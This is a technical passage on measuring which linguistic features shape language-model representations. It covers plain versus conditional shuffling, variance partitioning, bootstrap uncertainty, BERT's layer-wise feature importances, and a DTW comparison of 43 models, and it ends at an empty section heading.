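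Their six families of features ranged from the sound spectrum to grammar and word meaning. To describe meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it expressed personal values or beliefs. They then measured how much of the activity the features explained, how much each of three speech models from 2021 and 2022 explained, and how much the features and each model explained together. If A in the example were the features and B a speech model, the features would account for 0.15 of the 0.25 that the model explains, or 60 percent.

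The features accounted for nearly all the brain activity that the early layers of the real models could predict, and for a substantial majority of what the later layers could predict. Most of the agreement between these models and the brain therefore has a fairly simple explanation. Later layers lost acoustic detail that helped to predict the brain but gained information about grammar and meaning, a trade-off that the overall score does not show. The part of the prediction unique to a speech model is harder to interpret because Shimizu and colleagues used linear regression, so it could still come from the listed features if the brain and the model combine them nonlinearly.

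### Two features that always change together

The measures disagree most when two features cannot vary separately. In English, a present-tense verb changes form with its subject: "The boy sees the girl", but "The boys see the girl". Suppose a researcher lists the subject's number and the verb's form as two features. The object is the same in every sentence, and two sentences have a squared distance of 9 if they differ in both features and 0 if they differ in neither.

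Any two weights that add up to 9 predict these distances perfectly. A ridge penalty favours equal weights, since they have the smallest sum of squares. Without a penalty, the result can depend on the fitting algorithm or even on the order in which the researcher lists the features. Plain shuffling passes this arbitrary choice on to the importances:

| Weights (subject, verb) | Importances by plain shuffling |
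|---|---|
| 4.5 and 4.5 | 0.29 and 0.29 |
| 6 and 3 | 0.55 and 0.11 |
| 9 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

All three models make the same predictions. With equal weights, the two importances add up to only 0.58, although the features together explain everything. Shuffling one feature has a limited effect because the other still carries the same information.

Conditional shuffling gives both features an importance of zero in all three models. Each feature predicts the other without error, so there is no remainder to shuffle. Their unique shares are also zero.

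Zero is the right answer for someone deciding whether to add the verb's form to a model that already includes the subject's number. But it would be badly misleading as a description of the layer, because a reader who saw only the two zeros would conclude that neither feature affects the distances. Variance partitioning avoids this problem because it also gives the shared part, which is 1. Shuffling both features together, in the same order, avoids it too, because the score then falls from 1 to 0. It seems best to report two features as one if the stimuli cannot separate them.

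### Balanced stimuli

Researchers can often separate such features by choosing better stimuli. "Saw" has the same form after "the boy" and "the boys", so adding past-tense sentences would produce pairs that differ in the subject's number but not in the verb's form. More generally, researchers try to cross the features, so that every combination of values occurs equally often.

Even when the features are crossed, their differences are still correlated. For two yes-or-no features and n stimuli, the correlation is −1/(n − 2). With four sentences this is −0.5, which is why the earlier correlations with a single feature matrix were so misleading. With 7,680 sentences it is about −0.0001, which is negligible.

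If the subject and object agree in number in 90 percent of the sentences, the subject's unique share in the layer with weights of 9 and 1 falls from 0.99 to 0.51, and 0.48 of the variation becomes shared. The network hasn't changed, and regression still finds weights of 9 and 1. Importances and unique shares depend on both the network and the stimuli, so values measured on one set of stimuli don't apply to another.

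How often each value occurs also affects a feature's measured importance. When half the sentences have a plural subject, about half of the pairs differ in this feature. When only one sentence in ten does, 18 percent of the pairs differ, and the variance the feature produces falls by about 41 percent. With a verb that has ten equally common values, 90 percent of the pairs differ, which leaves few matching pairs to compare them with. Comparing one feature's importance between two layers tested on the same sentences is therefore safer than comparing two features within a layer.

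In the 2024 BERT paper, Jalouzot and colleagues used conditional shuffling and checked their four sets of sentences for correlated features. Strong correlations remained only in the set that combined all their linguistic phenomena, which had 25 features and 3,120 sentences. The 2025 conference version and the 2026 comparison use plain shuffling on a set of 7,680 sentences with relative clauses, and the 2026 paper describes the balanced design as important for reliable importance estimates. This is a reasonable defence of plain shuffling for sentences generated from a grammar. In ordinary text, however, long sentences, rare words and complicated syntax tend to occur together, so the choice between plain and conditional shuffling could change the results considerably.

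### Millions of pairs, thousands of sentences

The 7,680 sentences form 29,487,360 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because each sentence appears in many of them. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent items, treating the pairs as independent makes the standard error about 62 times too small, so almost any importance would look statistically significant.

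Splitting the data by sentence leaves the pairs between groups unused, and the share left unused grows with the number of groups. In the 2026 comparison, Jalouzot and colleagues divide the sentences into five groups and test on each in turn. A group of 1,536 sentences contains about 1.2 million pairs, so the five tests together cover 5.9 million pairs, or a fifth of the total.

Jalouzot and colleagues report the standard deviation across the five tests, which indicates how stable the results are. It doesn't directly measure how much they would vary with new sentences, because any two of the five models share three quarters of their training sentences. The sentences are also less varied than their number suggests. A grammar generates them from a limited vocabulary, so a test sentence is usually a new combination of familiar words. To support a claim about new verbs, a researcher would have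 to keep some verbs out of training.

Schütt and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the score with a bootstrap over stimuli. They draw stimuli at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, then recompute the score. The spread of the scores over many such sets shows how much the result depends on the choice of stimuli. Some stimuli appear more than once in a set, and the procedure ignores the zero distances between their copies. When the model has weights to fit, the cross-validation has to take place within each new set.

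Experiments on brains also involve a sample of people, and researchers usually want conclusions that hold for new people as well as new stimuli. For artificial networks, copies trained from different random starting weights can play the part of the people. Resampling people and stimuli at the same time seems the obvious approach, but it counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose that the choice of people contributes a variance of 2, the choice of stimuli 5 and the noise 1. The true variance is 8, but the double bootstrap gives 10. Resampling only the people gives 3 and resampling only the stimuli gives 6, since each includes the noise once. Schütt and colleagues combine the three results to cancel the surplus:

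$$2 \times (3 + 6) - 10 = 8.$$

They tested what happens without such precautions by simulating pairs of models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then running experiments on a small sample of them. Tests that accounted only for differences between people often found a difference between the models. The false positive rate should have been 5 percent, but it grew with the number of people and reached 60 percent with 40 of them, because adding people gave a more precise estimate of a difference that existed only in that sample of stimuli. With the bootstraps that resampled stimuli, the rate stayed below 5 percent. In further simulations, the corrected bootstrap estimated the variance accurately with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli.

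The same dependence affects the p-values from conditional shuffling. The proof by Chamma and colleagues assumes independent test samples, so it doesn't cover a test that treats each pair as a sample. One could instead recompute the importance for each bootstrap set of stimuli.

### Simulations with known importances

Nobody knows the correct feature importances in a real network, so a method's accuracy can only be tested on artificial data. The November 2025 version of the MLEM paper reports two sets of simulations. In the first, Jalouzot and colleagues built synthetic datasets with known feature importances, and MLEMs recovered these importances better than feature-reweighted RSA did. In the second, which used real language data, the importances MLEMs assigned to features such as gender and tense were more robust to noise.

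This is evidence that the method works on its main task, but its strength depends on how closely the synthetic data resemble a real layer. An MLEM has an advantage if the distances come from a formula like its own.

Accurate importances for a list of features also don't show that the list is correct. In one of their simulations, Gao and colleagues identified the true model 5.2 percentage points less often with fitted weights than with fixed weights.

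### Credit for a single pair

All these measures average over many pairs. For a single pair, an MLEM with a diagonal W predicts the squared distance as a sum with one term per feature, so the predicted squared distance, unlike the distance itself, can be divided exactly among the features. For "The boy sees the girl" and "The boys see the girls", the prediction is 9 + 1 = 10, so 90 percent comes from the subject's number and 10 percent from the object's.

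An interaction belongs to both features, and one convention splits it equally between them. If the features separately contribute 9 and 1 to the pair's squared distance and their interaction subtracts 1, the total is 9, and the features' shares are 8.5 and 0.5.

The division applies to the predicted squared distance, which may differ from the true one. In the layer where the two shifts point in similar directions, this pair has a squared distance of 14.8, of which 4.8 is not attributed to any feature. The weights also have to be fitted to the actual squared distances. A fit to ranks allows weights of 1.1 and 1 as well as 9 and 1, so the subject's share could be 52 percent or 90 percent.

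Other methods explain a single pair by the parts of the two inputs. BiLRP starts from the inner product of two representations and divides it among pairs of words or pixels, one from each input. If each representation is simply a sum of contributions from its words, the division is ordinary multiplication. Suppose that "boy" contributes (1, 2) and "smiles" (2, 0) to one sentence, while "girl" contributes (1, 1) and "smiled" (3, 0) to another. The representations are (3, 2) and (4, 1), and their inner product is 14:

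| | girl | smiled |
|---|---|---|
| **boy** | 3 | 3 |
| **smiles** | 2 | 6 |

Because real networks do more than sum their inputs, BiLRP traces each unit's activation back through the layers, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it. It does this for both stimuli and multiplies the results.

The table shows that "smiles" and "smiled" account for the largest part of the similarity, but it doesn't show whether this is because they are forms of the same verb, because both are verbs, or because both come last. An MLEM can separate these explanations if the researcher lists the properties and uses stimuli in which they vary independently. However, an MLEM gives the same explanation for every pair that differs in the same features, whereas BiLRP can show that two particular words matter in one pair of sentences and not in another.

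## How feature importance changes from layer to layer

Fitting a separate MLEM to each layer of a network, with the same sentences and features, shows how each feature's importance changes with depth. The importance is highest at the layer where the feature does most to separate the sentences. Training a probe on each layer shows how accuracy changes with depth, but accuracy and importance can follow very different patterns across layers.

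Suppose that three successive layers separate sentences only by tense and noun, in perpendicular directions:

| | Gap for tense | Gap for noun | Tense's share of the variation in squared distances | Accuracy of a probe for tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 3 | 1% | 100% |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 1 | 99% | 100% |

The probe's accuracy never changes, because any gap between past and present is enough for the probe to tell them apart. The importance of tense rises from layer 1 to layer 2 because the tense gap grows. It rises again from layer 2 to layer 3 because the noun gap shrinks while the tense gap stays the same.

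### Four sets of sentences for BERT

The main evidence from a real network comes from the 2024 study of BERT by Jalouzot and colleagues. BERT was already more than five years old, but they chose it because so many earlier findings about its layers were available for comparison. They wrote grammars that generated four sets of sentences:

| Set | Features | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 9 | 522 | Which princess sang? |
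| Relative clauses | 14 | 7,680 | The woman who sees the princess admires the actress. |
| Long-range agreement | 14 | 7,680 | The woman near the princesses sees the actress. |
| Large | 25 | 3,120 | Everyone sees himself. |

The short sentences differ mostly in properties of single words, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. The relative-clause set varies two structural features independently. The relative clause can attach to the subject or the object of the main verb, and it can lack its own subject ("who sees the princess") or its own object ("who the actress admires"). In the long-range set, a second noun can come between the subject and its verb and differ from the subject in number, as "princesses" does in the example. The large set combines all of these and adds more constructions, with a smaller vocabulary.

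For each layer and set of sentences, Jalouzot and colleagues fitted a separate MLEM to the vectors at BERT's special sentence marker. They kept W diagonal and measured each feature's importance by how much explained variance fell when they conditionally shuffled that feature.

### The order of features in BERT

In the short sentences, clause type (whether the sentence is a question or a statement, as in "Who smiles?" or "He smiles") is the most important feature in every layer. The type of subject ("He smiles" or "The boy smiles") and tense come next. Tense becomes more important in the middle layers and peaks at layer 5. The person of the subject ("I smile" or "He smiles") reaches statistical significance only from layer 7 on. BERT may begin to separate first-person from third-person sentences before layer 7, since a feature's importance can rise gradually before it crosses the significance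 threshold.

In the relative-clause set, the subject's grammatical number is important in every layer. The importance of the attachment site is negligible in the early layers, rises by about three orders of magnitude at layer 5, and stays high in the middle layers. It rises similarly in the long-range set, where a phrase such as "near the princesses" replaces the relative clause.

A thousandfold rise in importance requires a much smaller change in the distances. Explained variance grows with the fourth power of distance, because it grows with the square of a feature's weight and the weight is a squared distance. If the total variation in the layer stayed the same, the attachment site would only have to move the sentences about 5.6 times as far, since 5.6 to the fourth power is roughly 1,000.

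### Importance against decodability

The linear probes that Jalouzot and colleagues trained for comparison decode the attachment site almost perfectly in every layer, so their accuracy does not reveal any change in how it is represented at layer 5.

One reason may be that the attachment site is easy to read off the word order. In the example sentences, "who" is the third word when the clause belongs to the subject and the sixth when it belongs to the object. A representation that records each word's position is enough for a perfect score, without any analysis of the sentence's structure. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest that one could perhaps reconstruct the entire sentence from the vector, in which case every feature of the sentence would be recoverable too.

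Researchers were debating what probes show before MLEMs were introduced. In 2019, some proposed, based on probing results, that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, with syntax early and semantics later. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) describes how others disputed this because a probe might have learned the property in question during its own training.

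In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested whether probes could identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, in 25 models, from BERT to language models with eight billion parameters. In English, linear probes were right about 90 to 100 percent of the time in nearly every layer. Because a probe can score well by memorising words, they also trained the same probes on random labels, one for each word form. Accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points higher on the real labels than on the random ones, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

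The geometry of some of these models' representations changed drastically while the probes' accuracy stayed high. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a few directions accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance. This coincided with very large activations in a few units, up to about 8,000 in one Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. The average squared distance between two representations is proportional to their total variance, so those few directions account for most of the neural distances. Inflection can have little effect on the distances in these layers unless it lies along those directions, even if a probe detects it well.

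*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in speech models. It predicted the activations from several families of features and measured each family's unique share, the drop in explained variance when that family is left out.

In the speech model wav2vec2, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, in the best layer for each. Yet the features describing speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did. This contrast between probe accuracy and contribution was stronger in a version of the model trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, a probe could still detect speech sounds with some success, but removing the speech-sound features from the encoding model made almost no difference.

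Shen and colleagues found that vocabulary and syntax each had a unique share in every layer of BERT, and that vocabulary's share was always larger. They advise caution in ranking feature families, because a family described by more numbers or in more detail can explain more for that reason alone. This is less of a problem when comparing the same family across layers.

### Retrained and untrained copies

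As one of two controls on the BERT results, Jalouzot and colleagues repeated the analysis on 25 more copies of BERT, trained from different random seeds. For the short sentences, every copy had the same order of features: clause type, subject type, tense and subject person. The order is therefore not an accident of one training run. It could still depend on BERT's architecture or training text, which were the same for all the copies.

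The second control was an untrained BERT with random weights. Its feature importances need not be zero, because random weights can still place different sentences far apart, but they stayed nearly constant from layer to layer. The untrained network had the same architecture and received the same sentences, so training must have produced the rise in importance of tense at layer 5 and of subject person at layer 7.

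Features can often be decoded from a network that hasn't been trained. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested vision networks on artificial images with known shapes, textures and colours. In an untrained AlexNet network, a probe identified the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. On images of large letters made up of small letters, probes identified both the large and the small letters with more than 60 percent accuracy, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing.

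Newer language models also seem to change in their middle layers, although much of this evidence concerns a different property of the geometry. The intrinsic dimension of a set of representations is the number of independent directions in which they effectively vary, which is usually far below the number of units. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, measured it in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One of their contrasts is close to attachment site:

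- "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting."
- "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting."

After some early fluctuation, sentences of the second kind had the higher dimension until about the middle layers. The difference then reversed in four of the six models and disappeared in the other two. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the reversal may come from using the last word's representation, because the last word is inside the relative clause only in sentences of the first kind. The BERT study doesn't have this problem, since its marker is outside the sentence. But a difference in dimension doesn't measure how far apart two groups of sentences are, because each group can vary in the same number of directions while the two are still far apart.

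For ordinary text, the best evidence on the order in which features become important comes from Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*. They estimated the local dimension of the representations around each short excerpt, using its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 others, and predicted it from 46 properties of the excerpt. In Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Apertus, the predictions explained about a quarter of the variation in layer 2 and 44 to 55 percent in a middle layer. Removing four surface properties, such as the number of words and their average length, reduced the variation explained by 4 to 6 percentage points in layer 2 but only 2 to 3 in the middle layer. Pronouns, subjects and the structure around verbs became more prominent in deeper layers. This result, from text not generated by a grammar, agrees with the late rise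 of structural features in BERT.

### Clusters within clusters

Jalouzot and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to see how the ranking of features appears in the representations. This method places the sentences on a flat map so that their distances match the neural distances as closely as possible. On the layer 7 map for the relative-clause set, the sentences form two large clusters, one for singular and one for plural subjects. Each contains two smaller clusters, one per attachment site, which divide again by the main verb. This nesting follows the features' order of importance and first appears at layer 5, where the attachment site also rises in importance.

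Features that move a representation by unequal distances are enough to produce clusters within clusters. If three yes-or-no features move it by 6, 3 and 1 in perpendicular directions, their eight combinations are the corners of a box. Corners that differ only in the third feature are 1 apart, those that differ in the second are at least 3 apart, and those that differ in the first are at least 6 apart. A map of the box shows two large clusters, each containing two pairs. If all three distances are 3, the box is a cube and there are no clusters within clusters.

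The nesting in layer 7 is therefore a useful check that the importances describe something visible in the data, but it doesn't mean that BERT processes the features one inside another. In the box, the three features are unrelated. The order of the nesting also depends on which sentences are used. In the long-range set, the map of layer 8 divides first by the subject's number, then by the verb, and then by the attachment site.

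### Single units and whole layers

A feature can separate the sentences because a few units respond strongly to it or because many units each respond a little. To distinguish these cases, Jalouzot and colleagues used the short sentences to fit an MLEM to each of the 768 units in each of the 12 layers. For a single unit, the distance between two sentences is the difference between its two activations.

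The squared distance in a layer is the sum of the squared differences in its units, so many weak effects can add up to a strong one. Suppose that tense shifts each of 100 units by 1, and that everything else about the sentences adds independent, normally distributed variation to each unit, with a standard deviation of 1. Tense then explains 2 percent of the variation in the squared differences of a single unit, but 68 percent of the variation in the squared distances across all 100, because the unrelated variation partly averages out.

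In BERT, models of whole layers predicted better than models of typical units at every layer. From layer 4 on, the typical unit became harder to predict, which suggests that more of the information was spread over many units. At the same time, a growing number of exceptional units became almost as predictable as the whole layer. Jalouzot and colleagues also ranked the units by predictability and looked for the number of top units that gave the best MLEM. The optimum was between 10 and 100 units, and this group did better than any individual unit. It could not have done worse, however, because the search included groups of one unit.

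They then grouped the units of each layer by their importance profiles, using an algorithm called k-means. The 2025 conference version reports six clusters in layer 5:

| Main feature of the cluster | Units in the cluster | Units selective for that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | 258 | 258 |
| Tense | 136 | 130 |
| Subject type | 127 | 99 |
| Verb frequency | 126 | 71 |
| Subject animacy | 101 | 95 |
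| Subject gender | 20 | 11 |

Of the 768 units, 664 are selective for the main feature of their cluster, although BERT's training does not explicitly reward this specialisation. The proportion varies between clusters, and only just over half of the units in the last cluster are selective for gender. Jalouzot et al. (2024) divided each unit's importances by its explained variance, so a unit could count as fully specialised in tense even if tense explained very little of its activity.

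The abstract of the 2025 version reports specialised groups of units in all layers, but the 2024 results are more limited. There, layers 1 to 3 have one cluster for clause type and one for subject type. Layer 4 adds one for subject animacy, and layer 5 adds one for tense and a mixed cluster. From layer 6 to layer 12, only the clause type cluster and a mixed cluster remain. Subject person, which becomes significant from layer 7, never has its own cluster. The method picks the number of clusters that gives the cleanest overall separation, so a small group of specialised units could be hidden in a mixed cluster.

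Similarity between representations also does not depend on whether individual units are specialised. Rotating all the representations in layer 5 together would mix the units and could destroy every cluster in the table, but it would not change the neural distances or the importance of each feature for the layer as a whole.

### Why importance rises

A feature can become more important from one layer to the next in at least three ways. The network may newly compute it, amplify a difference that was already there, or reduce other variation so that the existing difference stands out. In the three-layer example, tense becomes more important in layer 2 because the network amplifies it, and in layer 3 because the noun gap shrinks.

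Amplifying one feature can produce the same geometry as shrinking another. Suppose layer 1 has a gap of 1 for tense and 3 for noun. Enlarging the tense gap to 3 makes both gaps 3, while reducing the noun gap to 1 makes both gaps 1. The two results differ only in overall scale, which affects neither explained variance nor rank correlation. Weights fitted to the original distances would differ, but BERT rescales its vectors at the end of every layer, so a difference in absolute size between two layers is hard to interpret.

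The variation that shrinks can also come from features missing from the list. In many of the 43 language models that Jalouzot and colleagues compared in 2026, the syntactic features are most important in the same middle layers where the MLEM as a whole predicts best. Either stronger syntactic differences or less variation from everything not on the list would produce this pattern.

Decodability sometimes helps identify new computation. If a probe fails in one layer and succeeds in the next, the network has probably made the feature available in a new form. In BERT, probes for the attachment site succeed from the first layer on, so the rise in importance at layer 5 cannot be due to information that was missing earlier. The network may still have computed something new from the information it already had. For example, an early layer could record only the position of "who", and layer 5 could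 turn this into a distinction between two sentence structures. A probe for the attachment site would succeed in both layers.

Amplification and suppression can also occur together. Hermann and Lampinen compared vision networks before and after training on one feature, such as shape. Probes for that feature became more accurate unless they were already perfect, while probes for the irrelevant features became less accurate but stayed above chance. They compared stages of training rather than layers, and accuracies rather than distances, but their results make it seem less likely that amplification or suppression acts alone in BERT.

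Separating the causes requires following a feature's direction from one layer to the next. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite each representation as a sum of a few learned directions, each ideally standing for one concept. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. As in similar models, each layer uses attention to bring in information from other words and a small network called an MLP to process each word separately. Both add their outputs to the layer's input.

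For each SAE direction in a layer's output, Laptev and colleagues looked for the most similar direction in the layer's input and in the output of each component:

- A close match in the input alone suggests that the layer carried the feature over.
- Close matches in the input and in a component's output suggest that the component processed an existing feature.
- A close match in a component's output alone suggests a new feature.
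- If there is no close match anywhere, the method gives no explanation.

After layer 18 of 26, fewer new features appeared and most features came from earlier layers. Laptev and colleagues tested whether the matches were more than a resemblance by removing the matched direction and checking whether the later feature disappeared. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, but the choice made little difference for matches in the two components.

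If the attachment site had its own SAE direction in BERT, this method could narrow down what happens at layer 5. Amplification should appear as processing, because a component would add to a direction that already exists. If only the other variation shrank, the direction should appear carried over. But the method compares only the angles between directions, so it would have to be combined with a measurement of the gap itself. The thresholds for a close match also differ from layer to layer, so whether a feature counts as processed or new is partly a matter of choice.

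## Comparing importance profiles between models

Importance profiles can be meaningfully subtracted across networks, unlike the representations themselves, because every profile lists the same features in the same order. Jalouzot and colleagues therefore compare two layers by the Euclidean distance between their profiles. If tense has an importance of 0.5 in one layer and 0.2 in another, and noun has 0.1 and 0.5, the layers are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart. The squared distance is a sum over features, here 0.09 from tense and 0.16 from noun, so it also shows which feature separates the layers most.

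The distance depends on how large the importances are as well as on which features are most important. Two layers with importances of (0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1) are 0.3 apart, although the same feature is most important in both. Two layers with (0.15, 0) and (0, 0.15) are closer, at 0.21, although they have no important feature in common. Such small importances are typical of layers that the MLEM predicts badly, because shuffling a feature can't reduce accuracy much when it is already low.

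### Aligning models of different depth

The layers of a 12-layer model have no obvious one-to-one match with those of a 48-layer model. Jalouzot and colleagues therefore compare whole models using dynamic time warping (DTW), a method from around 1970 for recognising words spoken at different speeds. *Computing and Visualizing Dynamic Time Warping Alignments in R* (Giorgino, 2009) gives the example of "now" and "nooow", which should count as nearly the same however long the vowel lasts.

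Applied to two models, DTW matches the first layer with the first and the last with the last. Every layer in between needs at least one partner, and the matching may never run backwards. Among all matchings that obey these rules, DTW finds the one with the smallest total distance. If d_ij is the distance between the profiles of layer i in one model and layer j in the other, the cheapest matching up to those two layers costs

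$$g_{ij} = \min\left(g_{i-1,j-1} + 2d_{ij},\;\; g_{i,j-1} + d_{ij},\;\; g_{i-1,j} + d_{ij}\right).$$

The first option advances one layer in both models, so its distance counts twice. The other two advance in only one model, so a layer in the other model is matched to an additional layer. Dividing the accumulated distance by the combined number of layers makes model pairs of different depths comparable. These are the default rules in Giorgino's package and in its Python equivalent, dtw-python, which Jalouzot and colleagues used.

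Take a single feature with importances (0, 0.4, 0) in a three-layer model and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0) in a five-layer one:

| Layer in the short model | Partners in the long model | Importance in both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

Every match is exact, so the distance between the models is zero. DTW does not penalize matching one layer to several, so the distance does not depend on how many layers the feature occupies. The position of the peak does not affect it either, since (0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0) also have a distance of zero.

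The order in which features peak still affects the distance, because all features must share one matching of layers. Suppose feature A has an importance of 0.4 in layer 2 of a four-layer model and feature B has the same importance in layer 3, while a second model has the two peaks in reverse order. No matching lines up both peaks, and the distance is 0.12.

One side effect is that the results are not always proper distances. Suppose the feature has no importance in any of a third model's three layers. The short model in the table is 0.067 from this model and the long one is 0.1 from it, because each layer with an importance of 0.4 adds to the distance. Yet the distance between the short and long models is zero, so if these were proper distances, both models would be equally far from the third. A flat map of the models, or a formula that predicts their distances, can only approximate such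 numbers.

### Forty-three language models

The first version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Salle, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2024) compared only three models. BERT and GPT-2 are Transformers, which use attention to combine information from different words. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads a text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. The stimuli were single words in short sentences, and the importance profiles of two layers were compared using a rank correlation that gave the most weight to the leading features. Part of speech was the most important feature in every layer of both Transformers. In Mamba, it was the most important only in the first and last layers, and the importance of a word's position jumped at around layer 10. The feature-based similarities had a correlation of 0.69 with those from RSA. Architecture seemed to matter, but three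 models were too few to separate its effect from that of differences in training.

The 2026 version covers 43 models from ten families, with between about 100 million and 14 billion parameters:

| Family | Architecture | Released | Models | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Transformer | 2019 | 4 | 117M–1.5B | about 10 billion |
| OPT | Transformer | 2022 | 5 | 125M–13B | 180 billion |
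| Pythia | Transformer | 2023 | 5 | 410M–12B | 207 billion |
| Mamba | State-space | 2023 | 5 | 130M–2.8B | 300 billion |
| Mamba-2 | State-space | 2024 | 5 | 130M–2.7B | 300 billion |
| Llama-3.2 | Transformer | 2024 | 3 | 1B–8B | about 9–15 trillion |
| OLMo-2 | Transformer | 2024–25 | 3 | 1B–13B | 4–5 trillion |
| RWKV-7 | Recurrent | 2025 | 5 | 191M–7.2B | 1.6–5.6 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Transformer | 2025 | 5 | 0.6B–14B | 36 trillion |
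| Ministral-3 | Transformer | 2025 | 3 | 3B–14B | 1–3 trillion |

All the models learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The stimuli were about 7,700 sentences with relative clauses, from a simplified version of the grammar used for BERT. The simplified version has only two verbs, "see" and "like". Twelve features describe each sentence. Three of them are the verb, the attachment site and the type of relative clause ("who sees the girl" or "who the girl sees"). The other nine are the number, gender and frequency of the main subject, the main object and the noun inside the clause.

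Jalouzot and colleagues represented each sentence by the vector at its final full stop, the only position at which these models have processed the whole sentence. They also tried joining the vectors of all the tokens, but dropped this because the distances then depended largely on the identity of particular words. The profiles therefore describe a model's representation at the end of a sentence, and its representations at other positions may be organised quite differently.

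They fitted a separate MLEM to each layer of each model and tested it on held-out sentences in five-fold cross-validation. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances was about 0.2 in the early and late layers and peaked at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle. Even a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranks, so much of the geometry depends on something other than the 12 features. Within a family, models of different sizes peaked at a similar relative depth, but that depth differed between families. DTW removes most of that difference before it compares the models.

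### What predicts the distance between two models

The 43 models form 903 pairs, each with a DTW distance. A map of these distances places models from the same family close together and shows a broad trend from older to newer models. To explain the distances, Jalouzot and colleagues fitted a second MLEM in which each stimulus is a language model. The features are the model's family, architecture class, release date, depth-to-width ratio, and numbers of parameters, layers, and training tokens.

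Release date was the most important property, followed by model family. The numbers of parameters, training tokens and layers contributed less, and architecture class and the depth-to-width ratio contributed little. Jalouzot and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor architecture class is the main influence on which linguistic features organise a model's layers.

Like the pairs of sentences, the 903 pairs of models are far from independent, and they come from only 43 models. If the test groups consist of whole models, each of the five groups contains eight or nine models and at most 36 pairs, of which about three are within a family. Release dates hardly vary within a family, so the finding about dates is based on roughly ten data points. A suitable significance test would shuffle the dates among the ten families and keep each family's models together. The text of the study also gives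 no accuracy for the second MLEM, so it's unclear how much of the variation between models the seven properties explain.

Date and family also overlap, because two models from the same family nearly always have almost the same release date. A small gap in dates therefore often indicates a shared family. Jalouzot and colleagues report only moderate correlations between the properties, but that doesn't rule out a strong overlap, because 828 of the 903 pairs combine different families, and the gap in dates among those ranges from months to six years. Plain shuffling divides importance between overlapping features somewhat arbitrarily, so the ranking of date above family is less secure than the finding that these two matter more than the other five.

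Jalouzot and colleagues included the release date as a stand-in for many changes, such as new kinds of attention, normalisation and position encoding, as well as different training data. The amount of training data is especially hard to separate from the release date. The five families released before mid-2024 were each trained on at most 300 billion tokens, and the five later ones on a trillion or more. If the release date largely predicts the token count, shuffling the token counts will have little effect, even if the additional text changed the profiles.

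The evidence is better for the number of parameters, which varies widely within families. The largest OPT model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet models of the same family still have similar profiles. But the choice of models favours this result. Jalouzot and colleagues left out the Pythia models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters because their MLEMs predicted almost nothing and did not reliably find the two syntactic contrasts. They also left out the 2.8-billion Pythia model, whose profiles looked unlike those of its neighbours, and suspected a damaged file. (They excluded one OPT model too, for the unrelated reason that its layers differ in width.)

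These four models were excluded because of their results, and they differed most from the rest of their family, though there are good reasons to distrust a profile from a model that the method cannot fit. Including them would have raised the number of pairs within the Pythia family from 10 to 36, and many of the new pairs would probably have had very different profiles. The claim that size matters little therefore applies only to models large enough for the method to work.

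The architecture comparison covers seven Transformer families, two closely related state-space families and one recurrent family. These are enough to show that a model with a different architecture doesn't necessarily have an unusual profile, but too few to estimate how much architecture matters in general.

### Pythia, Mamba and Qwen3

Comparing single layers shows which features are behind a similarity. Jalouzot and colleagues divided each model into eighths by depth and kept one layer from each. For every layer they kept, they looked for the closest and the farthest profile among the layers from other families in the same eighth. They present two of the results in detail:

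| Reference layer | Closest | Farthest | Feature that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, layer 14 | Mamba-790M, layer 21 | Qwen3-4B, layer 16 | Type of relative clause |
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 8 | Mamba2-780M, layer 14 | Qwen3-4B, layer 11 | Verb |

In the first comparison, the type of relative clause is the most important feature in both Pythia and Mamba, and maps of their representations show separate clusters for the two types. In the Qwen3 layer, this feature matters little and the clusters are hardly visible. In the second comparison, the verb is moderately important in Pythia and Mamba-2 but much more important in Qwen3, where sentences with "see" and "like" form sharper clusters.

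Qwen3-4B is a Transformer like Pythia-6.9B and is much closer to it in size than Mamba-790M is. The first comparison therefore shows that a similar architecture and size don't guarantee a similar profile, and that even very different models can have similar profiles. It also shows that the relative clause is one reason the profiles differ, which an RSA score could not show.

These are deliberately extreme cases. Each Pythia layer's partner is the best match among 38 candidates from other families, so it is weak evidence of how similar Pythia and Mamba are overall. Their training data could also explain the match. According to *Mamba* (2023), the Mamba models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, as were the Pythia models. The second MLEM includes the amount of training text but not its source, so it can't separate the effect of being released in the same year from the effect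 of training on the same text.

### Why the paths through the layers form loops

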